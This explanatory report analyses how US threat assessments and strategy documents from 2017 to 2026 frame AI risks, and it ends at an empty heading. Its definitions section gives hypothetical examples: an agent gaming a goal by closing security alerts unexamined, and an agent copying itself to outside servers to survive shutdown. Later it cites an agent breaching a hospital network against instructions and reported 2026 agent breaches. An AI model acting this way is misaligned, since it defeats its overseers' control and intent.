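# How US threat assessments and national security strategies describe risks from AI

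## The documents and the four ways they describe AI risk

The United States government regularly publishes documents that describe threats to the country and how it plans to respond. Some come from the intelligence agencies, and others from the Pentagon and the White House. Many of those published between 2017 and 2026 discuss artificial intelligence (AI), and they describe several dangers. A foreign government might steal an American AI model or use AI against American targets. The United States might move too slowly and let a rival overtake it. An American AI system might also fail, or act in a way its makers did not intend.

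The documents also differ in force, so the same sentence about AI can matter much more in one than in another. A report to Congress provides information, while a presidential memorandum can require an agency to finish a task by a set date.

### What each kind of document can make happen

The Annual Threat Assessment is the yearly report to Congress from the intelligence community (IC), the country's eighteen intelligence agencies and offices. Congress has required the report by law since December 2020. Under the U.S. Code's *Title 50—War and National Defense*, the Director of National Intelligence (DNI), who coordinates the agencies, must send it to the intelligence and armed services committees by the first Monday in February. The report must be unclassified, and the DNI may add a classified annex only to protect intelligence sources and methods. The DNI must also testify in open session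 if the committees ask. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *2023 Annual Threat Assessment of the U.S. Intelligence Community* (2023), which came out a month after the deadline, is also addressed to policymakers, soldiers and domestic law enforcement. Congress did not ask for recommendations, and nobody has to act on the report.

The National Security Strategy (NSS) is the President's statement of security aims. The law requires the President to send Congress one every year with the budget, and another within 150 days of taking office. Each strategy must cover the country's vital interests, its commitments abroad, the uses of its power and whether its capabilities are adequate. National Security Council staff usually compile the document for the President's signature, according to the U.S. Army War College's *National Security Strategy (NSS)*.

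Presidents publish these strategies much less often than the law requires. The public ones from this period date from 2017, 2022 and 2025. The Naval War College Foundation (2025), in *President Trump Releases National Security Strategy*, announced the latest on 8 December, almost six months after the 150-day deadline. The Congressional Research Service (2017), in *The 2015 National Security Strategy*, observed that the strategies have tended to set out general priorities without ranking them or explaining how the government would achieve each one. They rarely give officials specific tasks or deadlines.

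The National Defense Strategy (NDS) leads more directly to action. In it, the Department of Defense, which has also called itself the Department of War since September 2025, explains how the armed forces will serve the President's aims. Title 10 of the U.S. Code, as it stood in late 2024, requires the Secretary of Defense to give the strategy to the service chiefs, the combatant commanders and the defense committees of Congress every four years. The Secretary must also issue yearly planning guidance for applying it to the military's programs and budgets.

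Congress prescribed much of the strategy's contents. One item relevant to AI requires the Secretary to describe the most critical threats "posed by state or non-state actors". An AI system that goes wrong by itself fits that description badly because no actor is behind the threat, although the Secretary may discuss such failures elsewhere.

A presidential memorandum is an order to the executive branch. *Presidential Directives* (Congressional Research Service, 2019) explains that such memoranda have a legal effect similar to executive orders, and that a directive with continuing effect stays in force under later Presidents until one of them changes it. *What's the Difference Between an Executive Order and a Directive?* (Federation of American Scientists, 2013) cites a Justice Department opinion from 2000 that took much the same view. Each administration picks its own name for the series,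 so President Biden's memorandum on AI is NSM-25 and President Trump's is NSPM-11.

In October 2024, Biden signed the White House's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), which gave agencies tasks with deadlines of 30 to 540 days and told several of them to report back every year for at least five years. Trump rescinded it on 5 June 2026 in one sentence of the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which sets its own tasks, many of them due in 90 or 120 days. Some of the tasks depend on Congress for funding, and Trump's memorandum gives nobody a right to enforce it in court.

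An action plan has less force than a memorandum. In Executive Order 14179 (Federal Register, 2025), Trump told his advisers to draw up a plan for AI within 180 days. The White House published *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), a list of recommended steps, on 23 July. The law firm McDermott Will & Emery calls the plan's goals "nonbinding" in *White House releases "America's AI Action Plan"*. Bullock (2025), in *Ten Highlights of the White House's AI Action Plan*, expects the plan's value to depend on the executive orders and agency decisions that follow. An agency can ignore a recommended step without breaking any rule until such an order requires it.

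The main documents, in order of first publication, are the 2017 National Security Strategy (NSS), the 2018 National Defense Strategy (NDS), the threat assessments of 2019 and 2021 through 2026, the 2022 NSS and NDS, National Security Memorandum 25 (NSM-25, October 2024), the AI Action Plan (July 2025), the December 2025 NSS, the 2026 NDS, and National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 (NSPM-11, June 2026).

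### Four frames

In this report, a frame is the kind of danger that a passage about AI describes. Four frames cover most of the passages about AI in these documents.

In the adversary frame, a hostile state, terrorist group or criminal uses, steals or attacks AI. Examples include spies copying an American company's model and hackers corrupting the data that a military AI system relies on.

In the race frame, the danger is that the United States loses its lead in AI or adopts AI too slowly. In a statement on the opening page of the Action Plan, Trump says the United States must stay ahead while "our global competitors race to exploit these technologies". Passages about China often could fit either the race frame or the adversary frame. A passage has the adversary frame if the harm is something China does with AI, and the race frame if the harm is that China overtakes the United States. Some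 passages have both. In a paragraph of NSM-25 about espionage, the White House expects foreign states to take American AI for their own security goals, and it wants to protect American developers in order "to maintain a lead in foundational capabilities".

The own-system hazard frame covers harm with no hostile actor. The harm may come from an AI system that fails, behaves in unintended ways or can no longer be controlled, or from the US government's own use of AI, as when an agency uses a biased model to decide whom to watch. A clear example is NSM-25, in which the White House told agency heads to manage the risks of the AI they develop and use, including "unintended risks to human life or property".

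Other passages don't specify whose AI systems might cause harm. For example, the same memorandum warns near its start that "harmful outcomes could occur even without malicious intent". Such passages should be counted separately from warnings about the government's own systems, because they don't acknowledge that those systems might be the cause.

In the supplier frame, the danger is that an American company can withhold, disable or change an AI system the government depends on. Even a company that is not an enemy may have terms of use that rule out what a commander wants to do. In NSPM-11, the White House told agencies to ensure that "no commercial entity or adversary" can do this to a system that national security staff rely on for their missions. Because the phrase names both vendors and adversaries, that paragraph of the memorandum has both frames.

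### Misalignment and loss of control

Misalignment and loss of control are terms from AI safety research for hazards that can arise without a hostile actor. Misalignment means that an AI system pursues aims its developers or users did not intend. It differs from an ordinary error, in which a system fails at its intended task, as when software mistakes a bus for a tank. For example, a company might tell an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks by itself, to reduce the number of open security alerts. If the agent closes all of them without looking into any, it has efficiently reached a goal the company did not intend. This problem arises because developers train modern models on examples and feedback instead of writing their aims line by line. A model may learn an aim that matches the intended one during training but differs from it in use.

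Loss of control means that people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system. One example would be an agent that copied itself to outside servers and kept running after its operators shut down the original. Misalignment and loss of control can occur separately. An operator can switch off a misaligned chatbot, and people could lose control of a system that still follows its original instructions. Having both is more serious, because nobody could stop the system from pursuing the wrong aim.

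In NSPM-11, the White House defines steerability as the ability to shape a system's internal behavior so that it pursues given objectives, and controllability as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action. The memorandum does not use the terms "misalignment" or "loss of control", but a misaligned system is roughly one that its developers failed to steer, and loss of control is the absence of controllability.

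### The counting rule

To compare documents of very different length and purpose, this section counts the paragraphs and bullets that mention AI under each frame. Each one counts once for every frame it contains, however many sentences the frame fills, so the columns can add up to more than the number of paragraphs. One column is for hazards whose owner is unclear, and another is for paragraphs that mention AI but no risk.

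The following paragraph is invented, and comes from no government document:

> AI will change how the armed forces plan and fight. Foreign intelligence services are trying to steal American companies' AI models. If the Department adopts AI more slowly than its rivals, it will lose its advantage. Commanders must also watch for errors in the Department's own AI targeting software, which misidentified vehicles in two exercises. Foreign hackers could alter the data that this software depends on.

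The first sentence mentions no risk. The theft of models counts as an adversary passage, slow adoption as a race passage, and the targeting errors as an own-system hazard, because the software belongs to the Department and no enemy causes the errors. The hackers also fit the adversary frame, but each frame counts only once per paragraph. If the fourth sentence had been "AI systems can make errors", the hazard would have gone in the separate column, because the sentence would not have specified whose systems make the errors.

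Now suppose that the same writer had set the five sentences as five bullets.

| | One paragraph | Five bullets |
|---|---|---|
| Units that mention AI | 1 | 5 |
| Adversary | 1 | 2 |
| Race | 1 | 1 |
| Own-system hazard | 1 | 1 |
| Supplier | 0 | 0 |
| Hazard, owner not stated | 0 | 0 |
| No risk named | 0 | 1 |

The text is the same, but the own-system hazard now appears in one unit in five instead of every unit. Small differences between two documents therefore mean little, especially if one consists mostly of lists and the other of long paragraphs.

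The count also ignores length and placement, so a frame that takes up half a page counts the same as one that takes up a clause, and a line on the opening page counts the same as an item deep in a list. Word counts don't measure concern either, because officials can repeat a phrase about leadership in every preamble and do nothing about it, or mention a hazard once, in an order with a deadline. In NSM-25, the White House gave the AI Safety Institute, a body in the Commerce Department, 180 days to seek voluntary tests of at least two frontier models (the most capable general-purpose models of their time) before their release. In a count, that order weighs no more than a sentence of general policy. How threat language affects policy is a separate question for scholars of securitization, the practice of presenting an issue as so grave a threat that it justifies exceptional measures.

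Much of the material is also secret. The law requires the President to send the NSS to Congress in classified form and makes an unclassified summary optional. Biden's memorandum has a classified annex, which the White House says deals partly with adversaries' use of AI. A count of the public text will therefore understate the memorandum's use of the adversary frame, and nobody outside the government can estimate by how much.

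Two careful readers may also classify the same passage differently. AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies maintained by the Emerging Technology Observatory at Georgetown University, tags the risks in each document, and a second editor is supposed to check the tags. Its entry for NSM-25, *National Security Memorandum on AI*, lists nine risk factors. Its entry for the Action Plan, *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), lists fourteen governance strategies and no risk factors, although Bullock praises the plan's section on the national security risks of frontier models. Neither entry has had its second check, so the gap may only reflect unfinished work. A single reader's tally is open to the same doubt.

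A tally also requires reading the whole document. NSM-25 lists the risks from the agencies' own AI in its fourth section, so a reader who stopped after the opening pages might conclude that the memorandum was mostly about competitors. When only part of a document has been read, it is better to name that part and give no numbers.

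## The Annual Threat Assessments of 2019 to 2025

Between 2023 and 2025, the intelligence agencies moved AI from the edges of the Annual Threat Assessment into its chapters on China and Russia. They also dropped the few sentences about harm from AI that involved no enemy. These findings rest on the 2023, 2024 and 2025 reports and may not apply to those of 2019, 2021 and 2022, which all predate the release of ChatGPT in November 2022.

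The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) publishes the Annual Threat Assessment, which its National Intelligence Council, a body of senior analysts, prepares with the other intelligence agencies. In each introduction, ODNI states that the report focuses on the most direct and serious threats over the next year. That horizon leaves little room for dangers from AI systems that nobody has built yet, but it does not rule them out, because ODNI also covers threats "where a near-term focus may help head off greater threats in the future". The 2023 report, for example, has a chapter on climate change.

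The 2023 and 2024 assessments were also seven weeks out of date when they appeared, a delay that matters more for AI than for slower-changing subjects such as Russian missile silos. ODNI's *Annual Threat Assessment of the U.S. Intelligence Community* (2023) draws on information up to 18 January, and a news release from ODNI (2023) announced it on 8 March. The *Annual Threat Assessment* (2024) draws on information up to 22 January, and a news release from ODNI (2024) announced it on 11 March. The *Annual Threat Assessment* (2025) is dated March and draws on information up to 18 March.

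Analysts use words such as "may", "probably" and "almost certainly" to show how likely they think a judgment is to be true. The meaning of several passages on AI depends heavily on which of these words the analysts chose.

### 2023: a short passage on technology

In the 2023 report's chapter on China, AI appears once, in the last bullet on influence operations. The agencies wrote that China was rapidly improving its AI and its analysis of large data sets, "which could expand beyond domestic use". This describes a risk from an adversary's AI, but the agencies did not specify whether they expected China to sell surveillance systems abroad, spy on foreigners or produce propaganda. Elsewhere in the chapter, they called China the top threat to American technological competitiveness and discussed chips, critical minerals, batteries, solar panels and drug ingredients, but not AI.

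AI gets more attention in a section called "Developments in Technology", part of a chapter on transnational issues. The agencies judged that new technologies, particularly AI and biotechnology, were spreading faster than companies and governments could "shape norms, protect privacy, and prevent dangerous outcomes". That sentence mentions no hostile actor, and the agencies gave no example of a dangerous outcome. The companies and governments that fall behind could be American, but the agencies did not specify, so the passage counts as a hazard whose owner is unclear.

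The agencies expected the combination of powerful computers, big data and machine learning, the technique behind most current AI, to have "broad yet unidentified consequences" for defense, the economy and political stability. Most of the rest of the section is about adversaries. Foreign governments collect data on Americans to improve their spying and their attacks, and less sophisticated intelligence services buy advanced tools on the open market. In June 2022, China had 173 of the world's most powerful supercomputers and the United States had 128.

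A search for the term "AI" will miss some relevant material. In a section on digital repression, the agencies expected governments to exploit "automated surveillance and identity resolution techniques". Such tools often rely on AI, for example to match a face in a crowd to a photograph on file, but the passage doesn't mention AI, so the counting rule excludes it.

Avril Haines, then the DNI, testified about the report before the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence on the day of its release. ODNI's summary at the head of *DNI Haines Opening Statement on the 2023 Annual Threat Assessment* (2023) lists the four states she emphasized (China, Russia, Iran and North Korea), then transnational issues "such as climate change, terrorism, and emerging technologies". Emerging technologies have much the same place there as in the written report, and the summary does not name AI. It is too short to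 show whether Haines went further than the written report in her full remarks or in her answers to senators.

### 2024: AI's "industrial age"

The 2024 report mentions AI in many more places than the 2023 report did. It comes up in thirteen paragraphs and bullets, including one in the foreword.

| Place in the 2024 report | Subject | Frame |
|---|---|---|
| Foreword | Competition with authoritarian states, which exploits AI to sway world opinion | Adversary |
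| China, technology | Drive for scientific superiority, partly through theft, with AI as a priority | Adversary, race |
| China, technology | A state-owned company's planned investment; China's plan for AI governance | No risk named |
| China, military | AI for missile guidance, finding targets and autonomous systems | Adversary |
| China, influence operations | Experiments with generative AI | Adversary |
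| China, intelligence operations | AI for analyzing large data sets | Adversary |
| Russia, influence operations | Possible use of generative AI to reach Western audiences | Adversary |
| Disruptive Technology | AI and biotechnology outpacing norms | Hazard, owner not stated |
| Disruptive Technology | AI's "industrial age" and its consequences | Race; hazard, owner not stated |
| Disruptive Technology | Chinese AI for surveillance and weapons; Chinese firms' lead in some fields | Adversary, race |
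| Disruptive Technology | Generative AI in Chinese drug research | No risk named |
| Disruptive Technology | Russian deepfakes | Adversary |
| Digital Authoritarianism | Generative AI for repressing critics abroad | Adversary |

Five of the thirteen passages are in the section on disruptive technology, which opens with a revised version of the 2023 sentence about norms. Companies and governments still struggle to keep up, but the norms now concern "civil liberties, privacy, and ethics", and the phrase about preventing dangerous outcomes is gone. The agencies then predict that combinations of new technologies could quickly produce "asymmetric threats" to American interests, such as advanced drones. In military writing, asymmetric threats are ways for a weaker opponent to hurt a stronger one.

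The report's broadest claim about AI is that advances in the field "are moving AI into its industrial age", with potentially huge economic effects "for both winners and followers" and with "unintended consequences". The agencies do not explain the metaphor, which presumably refers to a shift from laboratory work to mass production. They add that generative AI, which produces text, images or designs on request, could help a country discover new technologies and so compete better.

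Their examples of unintended consequences are rampant deepfakes (realistic but fabricated images, audio or video), misinformation, AI-generated computer viruses, and new chemical weapons. Few of these are accidents, since someone has to decide to make and use a chemical weapon, for example. "Unintended" fits best if it refers to the intentions of a developer who built a general-purpose tool and did not want anyone to use it that way. On that reading, the danger could come from a stranger misusing an American company's model, but the agencies did not say whose models they had in mind.

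The paragraph does not describe a system that malfunctions, pursues the wrong aim or escapes its operators' control. The report does not mention misalignment or loss of control, under those names or any others.

Some of these classifications are open to argument. The table uses the adversary frame only where the agencies identified a hostile actor. Including the unnamed people who would make the viruses or fly the drones would raise the adversary total from nine passages to eleven.

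The warning about weapons is the most alarming sentence about AI in the report, but the rest of the unclassified text gives no detail to support it. In the section on biological weapons, the agencies list bioinformatics, synthetic biology, nanotechnology and genome editing as advances that could enable new threats, but not AI. They write that terrorists were circulating instructions for toxic weapons online, but do not consider whether a chatbot might improve those instructions. In the section on cybercrime, they explain that cheap, anonymous online infrastructure has made ransomware easier for newcomers, but do not mention AI-generated viruses.

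The passages on China are more concrete. The Chinese military was researching AI for missile guidance, target detection and identification, and autonomous systems. China's intelligence services were using AI more to analyze data as they stepped up monitoring of political targets abroad. Chinese companies already led the world in voice and image recognition, video analysis and mass surveillance technology. Another bullet says Chinese researchers had called generative AI "revolutionary" for developing new drugs, which takes more than ten years and billions of dollars on average. The agencies named no danger in that work, so the bullet counts as a passage without a risk.

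The agencies wrote that China's influence operations were becoming more sophisticated, "including experimenting with generative AI". In the next sentence, they wrote that TikTok accounts run by a Chinese propaganda arm reportedly targeted American candidates in the 2022 midterm elections, but they did not claim that these accounts used generative AI.

The same document describes Russia's use of AI with different degrees of certainty. In the Russia chapter, the agencies wrote that people running influence operations "may use new technologies, such as generative AI". In the technology section, they wrote that Russia "is using AI to create deepfakes" and was developing the ability to fool experts, and that people in war zones and unstable countries may be among the most valuable targets. The two statements about Russia may refer to different groups of Russians. Still, someone who read only the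 Russia chapter would think of the threat as a possibility, though the technology section presents it as a fact.

The section on digital repression covers governments that pursue their critics abroad. At least 74 countries bought commercial spyware from private companies between 2011 and 2023, and the agencies expected governments to use generative AI as well in the next several years. They did not explain how. One guess is that governments could use it to impersonate a dissident's friends or flood a diaspora's online forums.

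The chapters on Iran and North Korea contain nothing about AI. The agencies describe Iranian hackers who obtained or tried to obtain American voter information in 2020 and sent threatening emails to voters. For North Korea, they describe cryptocurrency thefts, technology workers who earn money for the government abroad, and new drones that resemble American models. The public text doesn't show whether AI played little part in these activities or whether the agencies kept what they knew about its role secret.

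### 2025: threats by perpetrator

The 2025 report has no general section on technology, only one each under China and Russia. ODNI explains in the foreword that the report covers threats "by actor or perpetrator", starting with drug cartels, terrorists and other criminals and then China, Russia, Iran and North Korea in turn. A short final chapter is about cooperation among the four states. The foreword does not mention AI, which first appears on page 13, in the China chapter. Eight paragraphs and bullets in the report mention it.

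| Place in the 2025 report | Subject | Frame |
|---|---|---|
| China, technology | Drive to surpass the United States, partly through theft, with AI as a priority | Adversary, race |
| China, technology | Government spending on AI and other technologies | No risk named |
| China, technology | Strategy for 2030; surveillance, weapons and deception | Adversary, race |
| China, influence operations | AI to improve operations and avoid detection | Adversary |
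| China, influence operations | AI-generated news anchors and profile pictures | Adversary |
| Russia, technology | AI on and off the battlefield | Adversary |
| Russia, technology | Deepfakes and AI-enabled equipment against drones | Adversary |
| Russia, technology | Work with China and other partners on AI to reduce Western influence | Adversary |

The agencies' main judgment is that China "almost certainly" has a national strategy to overtake the United States and become the most influential country in AI by 2030. "Almost certainly" applies to the strategy's existence and purpose. The agencies did not estimate its chance of success or the size of the US lead, and they did not define influence.

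The surrounding evidence is mixed. The agencies described a boom in generative AI, with many new Chinese models, and hundreds of billions of dollars in government spending on priority technologies, including AI. They also expected China to struggle with advanced chips. Chinese firms had made 7-nanometer chips with older machines, but would find it hard to make good ones in large numbers without extreme ultraviolet lithography, the process that prints the finest circuits. This matters for the AI race because developers need large numbers of advanced chips to train the most capable models. However, the agencies linked the chips to cryptocurrency mining and mobile phones, so a count of passages on AI leaves out their paragraph on chips.

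The agencies wrote that the Chinese military "probably plans" to use large language models, the systems that power chatbots, to generate deceptive information, create fake news, imitate personas and "enable attack networks". The last phrase could refer to networks of fake accounts or to hacking, and the agencies didn't say which. This assessment describes plans and is not evidence that the military had already used language models in these ways.

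The agencies had firmer evidence on influence operations. In 2024, pro-China online actors used AI-generated news anchors and fake accounts with AI-generated profile pictures to sow division over drug use, immigration and abortion. This example is more specific than the "experimenting" described a year earlier. The agencies expected China to use such operations more regularly as AI helped it avoid detection. They did not estimate how many people saw the material or say whether it changed anyone's mind.

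A bullet directly under the paragraph on the 2030 strategy describes Chinese theft of "hundreds of gigabytes of intellectual property" from companies in Asia, Europe and North America. The agencies add that Chinese entities were involved in as many as 80 percent of American economic espionage cases as of 2021. Despite the bullet's placement, they did not say that any of the stolen material concerned AI. The 2024 and 2025 reports mention theft and AI together in general descriptions of China's technology policy, but neither describes the theft of an American AI model.

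The agencies gave more attention than before to Russia's use of AI in war. They described "nascent AI applications" on and off the battlefield and equipment that uses AI against drones in Ukraine. They expected this experience to improve Russian tactics in any later conflict with the United States or its NATO allies. Russia also wanted to work more closely on AI with China and other members of BRICS, a group of large non-Western economies. The passage on this cooperation counts as an adversary passage because the agencies presented the cooperation partly as an effort to reduce Western influence, but a stricter reader might find no specific danger in it.

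AI is missing from the chapters on Iran and North Korea, as it was in 2024. The main example of Iranian influence operations is a June 2024 incident in which an officer or agent of Iran's Revolutionary Guards used a hacked email account to send a deceptive message to people inside Donald Trump's campaign. For North Korea, the agencies emphasized cryptocurrency thefts worth hundreds of millions of dollars a year. The chapter on criminals and terrorists does not mention AI either, although the agencies wrote there that criminals were using "enabling technologies" to expand into new markets.

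### The tallies

The table below covers the 2024 and 2025 reports in full. It omits 2023 because the passages described above come only from that report's chapters on individual states and on global issues.

| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Paragraphs and bullets that mention AI | 13 | 8 |
| Adversary | 9 | 7 |
| Race | 3 | 2 |
| Own-system hazard | 0 | 0 |
| Supplier | 0 | 0 |
| Hazard, owner not stated | 2 | 0 |
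| No risk named | 2 | 1 |

The drop from thirteen passages to eight is weak evidence of how seriously the agencies took AI. The 2025 report is about ten pages shorter, and its longest paragraph on AI combines material that was spread over several passages the year before. The counts are also small enough that one or two judgment calls could change them noticeably. For example, the passage on a Chinese company's plan to invest at least $13.7 billion in AI and other industries is counted here as describing no risk, but another reader might consider it evidence of a race.

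The zeros for own-system hazards and suppliers are harder to dispute. The closest thing to an exception is the 2024 passage about companies and governments failing to shape norms on privacy and civil liberties, since some of those companies and governments must be American. Moving that passage into the own-system row would give the row one case in two years.

The passages about the AI race are also narrower than those in the White House documents. Apart from the general remark about winners and followers, the agencies' passages all concern China's ambitions or achievements. The agencies did not warn in any of them that the United States was adopting AI too slowly. Such a warning would amount to criticism of American policy, which Congress does not ask the agencies to assess.

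### How the layout shapes the content

Under its new layout, the 2025 assessment moved several sentences about AI from the technology section to the country chapters. The 2024 statement that Chinese companies led the world in image recognition and mass surveillance reappeared almost word for word in the China chapter, along with the list of Chinese uses of AI, from smart cities to intelligent weapons. The sentence on Russian deepfakes went to the Russia chapter.

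The agencies dropped the two passages about AI hazards that were not attributed to a particular actor, and did not move them to another section. This removed the concern about norms, the "unintended consequences" and the reference to AI-generated viruses and new chemical weapons. The remaining material on AI was all tied to foreign governments.

Other subjects changed in a similar way. A danger that no one had deliberately caused could stay in the report if the agencies could connect it to a foreign government's conduct. Climate change had a chapter in 2023 and a section in 2024. In 2025, the report mentioned melting sea ice as an opportunity for Chinese shipping and energy companies in the Arctic. The 2024 report covered pandemics in a section on global health, where the agencies were divided over the origin of COVID-19. The 2025 report covered them in the China chapter and emphasized Beijing's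 secrecy and the CIA's new view that a research-related origin was more likely than a natural one.

The layout may not be the cause, however. The Trump administration took office two months before the 2025 report, and officials with different priorities could have chosen both the new arrangement and the subjects to drop. A separate technology section also did not guarantee attention to American systems, since the 2023 and 2024 reports each had one and neither discussed a failure of American AI. The 2024 layout already emphasized adversaries. ODNI divided most global issues into "Contested Spaces" and "Shared Domains", and put technology under contested spaces with weapons of mass destruction and digital repression, while climate, health and migration went under shared domains.

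The assessments also omit accidents involving foreign AI, and the legal limits on assessing Americans cannot explain this omission. The agencies consider foreign accidents in other fields. In 2023 they wrote that the security of Russia's nuclear material remained a concern, and that poor training and weak inspection could lead to leaks from biological research. In 2025 they discussed a possible research accident in China at length. Yet in 2024 they described Chinese research on autonomous systems and AI for identifying targets without discussing what would happen if the software made a mistake. A Chinese system that wrongly judged an American ship to be about to fire could start a crisis that neither government wanted. Even a report that sorts threats by perpetrator could easily cover that danger in its chapter on China.

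## The 2026 Annual Threat Assessment

The 2026 assessment brought back a section on technology and covered the need to keep people in control of AI, which the previous three reports had not done. It left out almost all of the 2025 assessment's material on how China and Russia use AI.

ODNI published the report on 18 March 2026, more than six weeks after the legal deadline. The agencies had used information up to 14 March, so the report was much more current on release than the 2023 and 2024 reports. Tulsi Gabbard, then the DNI, presented it to the Senate intelligence committee the same day and to the House intelligence committee the next day.

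*ODNI Releases 2026 Threat Assessment* (Wang, 2026), published in the legal publication Lawfare, outlines the report's three parts. The first covers threats to the homeland, such as drug cartels, terrorism and missiles. The second, "Technological Challenges", is about two pages long and deals only with AI and quantum computing. The third covers warfare, space, hacking and weapons of mass destruction, then each region of the world. In *DNI Gabbard Opening Statement as Delivered to SSCI*, Gabbard (2026) told senators that this order followed the priorities in the President's National Security Strategy. China, Russia, Iran and North Korea no longer have their own chapters, only short overviews within the regional sections.

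### Nine passages on AI

Nine paragraphs and bullets in the 2026 report mention AI, compared with thirteen in 2024 and eight in 2025.

| Place in the 2026 report | Subject | Frame |
|---|---|---|
| Foreword | AI and quantum computing will affect national security | No risk named |
| Technological Challenges, opening | Competition for leadership; unspecified new risks | Race; hazard, owner not stated |
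| AI | Definition of AI; need for human control | Hazard, owner not stated |
| AI | Rivals' progress challenges American advantages | Race |
| AI | Uses in war, hacking and intelligence; "risk of AI autonomy" | Hazard, owner not stated |
| AI | Importance of advanced chips | No risk named |
| AI | China's aim to lead the world in AI by 2030 | Race |
| Military | Drones combined with AI for surveillance and targeting | No risk named |
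| China overview | Efforts to depend less on the United States for chips and AI | Race |

Four passages use the race frame, and three describe a hazard without specifying whose system would cause it. The own-system and supplier frames are absent, as they were in 2024 and 2025. The adversary frame, which appeared in seven of the eight passages in 2025, is also absent.

The last count is zero only under a strict reading. The agencies wrote in one bullet that uncrewed systems would make real-time surveillance and targeting possible "for many militaries", particularly in combination with AI. Some of those militaries are surely hostile to the United States, and counting the bullet as an adversary passage would bring the total to one. The counting rule also leaves out a bullet on autonomous weapons in Ukraine and a paragraph on how a war over Taiwan could cut off American access to chips, because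 neither mentions AI.

The change in layout probably explains part of the drop. In 2025, the passages about adversaries were all in the chapters on China and Russia, which the agencies have now shortened and scattered. The 2026 assessment no longer mentions AI-generated news anchors, the Chinese military's plans for large language models, or Russia's AI-enabled counter-drone equipment. Nothing in it suggests that the agencies have changed their minds about any of these.

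Hazards not attributed to a specific actor disappeared in 2025 along with the technology section and returned with it in 2026, under the same administration. The change in layout is therefore a more likely reason for their absence than the change of president, though two changes of format are little evidence. The specific examples from 2024 did not return. In the section on weapons of mass destruction, the agencies again leave AI out of their list of advances that could create new biological threats. They do warn that such advances could lead to the accidental release of pathogens, so they were willing to consider accidents in other fields.

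The agencies used firmer language about the AI race in 2026 than in 2025. In 2025, they judged that China "almost certainly" had a strategy to become the most influential country in AI by 2030. In 2026, they wrote without qualification that China "aims to displace the U.S. as the global AI leader" by 2030. They described the United States as the current leader and argued that its lead was pushing other powers to build competing AI industries. They credited China with a large pool of talent, extensive data, government money and growing foreign partnerships, but did not say how far behind it was. As in earlier years, they did not warn that the United States was adopting AI too slowly.

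### Whose machines?

The agencies ended the report's definition of AI with a warning that it is "essential to make sure that humans maintain control of the machines" and of how people use AI. ODNI (2026) used stronger words in the written statement for the Senate hearing, saying it would be critical "to ensure that humans remain in control" of AI's use and of any machines that might "autonomously violate the interests of the American people" in any field. Gabbard repeated this almost word for word at both hearings.

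The machines could be foreign or American. A Chinese drone that attacked a US ship on its own initiative would fit the sentence, and so would an American company's AI agent that broke into a hospital's network against its operator's instructions. Some of the wording suggests foreign machines, since the statement introduces AI as something that is "changing the threat landscape" and the next paragraph is about China. But American officials can do little to ensure that Chinese commanders control Chinese weapons, while they can set rules for their own agencies and companies, so the call for control makes most sense for American systems. The passage therefore counts as describing a hazard whose owner is unclear.

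This sentence comes closest to describing loss of control of any in the 2023 to 2026 threat assessments and their opening statements, because the machine does the harm and the statement mentions no enemy behind it. It still does not meet the definition used in AI safety research. A weapon can harm Americans autonomously while doing what its owner wants, and the statement does not mention a system that people cannot correct or stop.

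The agencies were much clearer about quantum computing than about AI. They explained that a powerful enough quantum computer, which nobody has built yet, could break the encryption that protects financial, medical and government data. They did not explain step by step how AI could cause harm, and they gave no example of a machine that had escaped human control. They made these statements months before the public learned of the breaches by American AI agents in the summer of 2026.

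The sentence is also a recommendation, and it contains no estimate of likelihood. Gabbard told senators that she was presenting the intelligence community's assessments, not her own opinions, and introduced many claims with "The IC assesses". She used the phrase for the claim that AI was advancing rapidly, but not for the sentence about human control. Congress could not tell from that sentence whether the agencies considered such an event likely in the coming year.

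### Autonomy in weapons

The agencies wrote that AI had already influenced targeting and sped up decisions in recent conflicts, which they called a significant shift in modern warfare. It could also help engineers design weapons, be used in cyberattacks and cyber defense, and give uncrewed vehicles more autonomy. In intelligence work, it lets analysts quickly make sense of huge data sets.

The agencies then warned that these applications carry risks, and that "careful human engineering" must reduce the "risk of AI autonomy" before anyone deploys them broadly. They did not say what the risk was. It could be that a weapon mistakes a civilian truck for a military one, or starts a fight its commanders did not want. The timing of the warning is odd, because the agencies had just written that militaries had already used AI to choose targets. They did not name the conflicts or the militaries.

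This bullet is the report's best candidate for an own-system hazard. The analysts who use AI to sort data must include American ones, so the warning covers their tools too. Because the agencies did not say this explicitly, the table leaves the own-system total at zero. Reclassifying the bullet would raise the total to one of nine passages, the first own-system passage in the three reports from 2024 to 2026.

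Elsewhere, the agencies treated autonomous weapons mainly as a reason for armies to adapt faster. In Ukraine, the spread of "remotely operated or autonomous weapons systems" had led both sides to devise new measures and countermeasures within weeks. The phrase covers both remotely operated drones, which a soldier steers by video and orders to strike, and autonomous weapons, which may select targets without him. Human control is much harder to maintain over the second kind, but the agencies did not discuss that problem there.

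### If China overtakes the United States

The written statement probably contains a mistake. After describing China's aim to lead the world by 2030, it says that "even if China does completely overtake the U.S.", the widespread adoption of AI "poses risks". This implies that one might expect a Chinese lead to remove the risks of AI, which makes little sense coming from an American intelligence chief. Adding "not" after "does" would fix this, because the sentence would then mean that AI poses risks even if the United States keeps its lead.

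The prepared remarks in ODNI's *DNI Gabbard Releases 2026 Annual Threat Assessment of the U.S. Intelligence Community* (2026) contain the same wording, but this does not show that it was intentional, since both copies presumably come from one draft. Gabbard omitted the clause at the Senate hearing and in her remarks to the House committee the next day (Gabbard, *DNI Gabbard Opening Statement as Delivered to HPSCI*, 2026).

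| Version | China's aim to lead by 2030 | Clause on China overtaking | Adoption of AI at scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written statement | Included | Included | "poses risks" |
| Senate, 18 March | Omitted | Omitted | "poses serious risks" |
| House, 19 March | Included | Omitted | "poses serious risks" |

The omission could mean that someone noticed the error, or that Gabbard wanted to shorten the text or avoid suggesting in public that China might win.

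The more important change may be the word "serious". DNI Gabbard told Congress twice that adopting AI at scale was itself a serious risk, whereas a passage about an AI race would warn against adopting it too slowly. It is unclear whose adoption she meant. The report mentions adoption of AI at scale only as one of China's strengths. In the written statement and the House remarks, the sentence about adoption directly follows one about China, so she may have meant Chinese adoption. At the Senate hearing, she mentioned China earlier and put the sentence on human control in between, which makes the risk sound general.

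### The extortion case of August 2025

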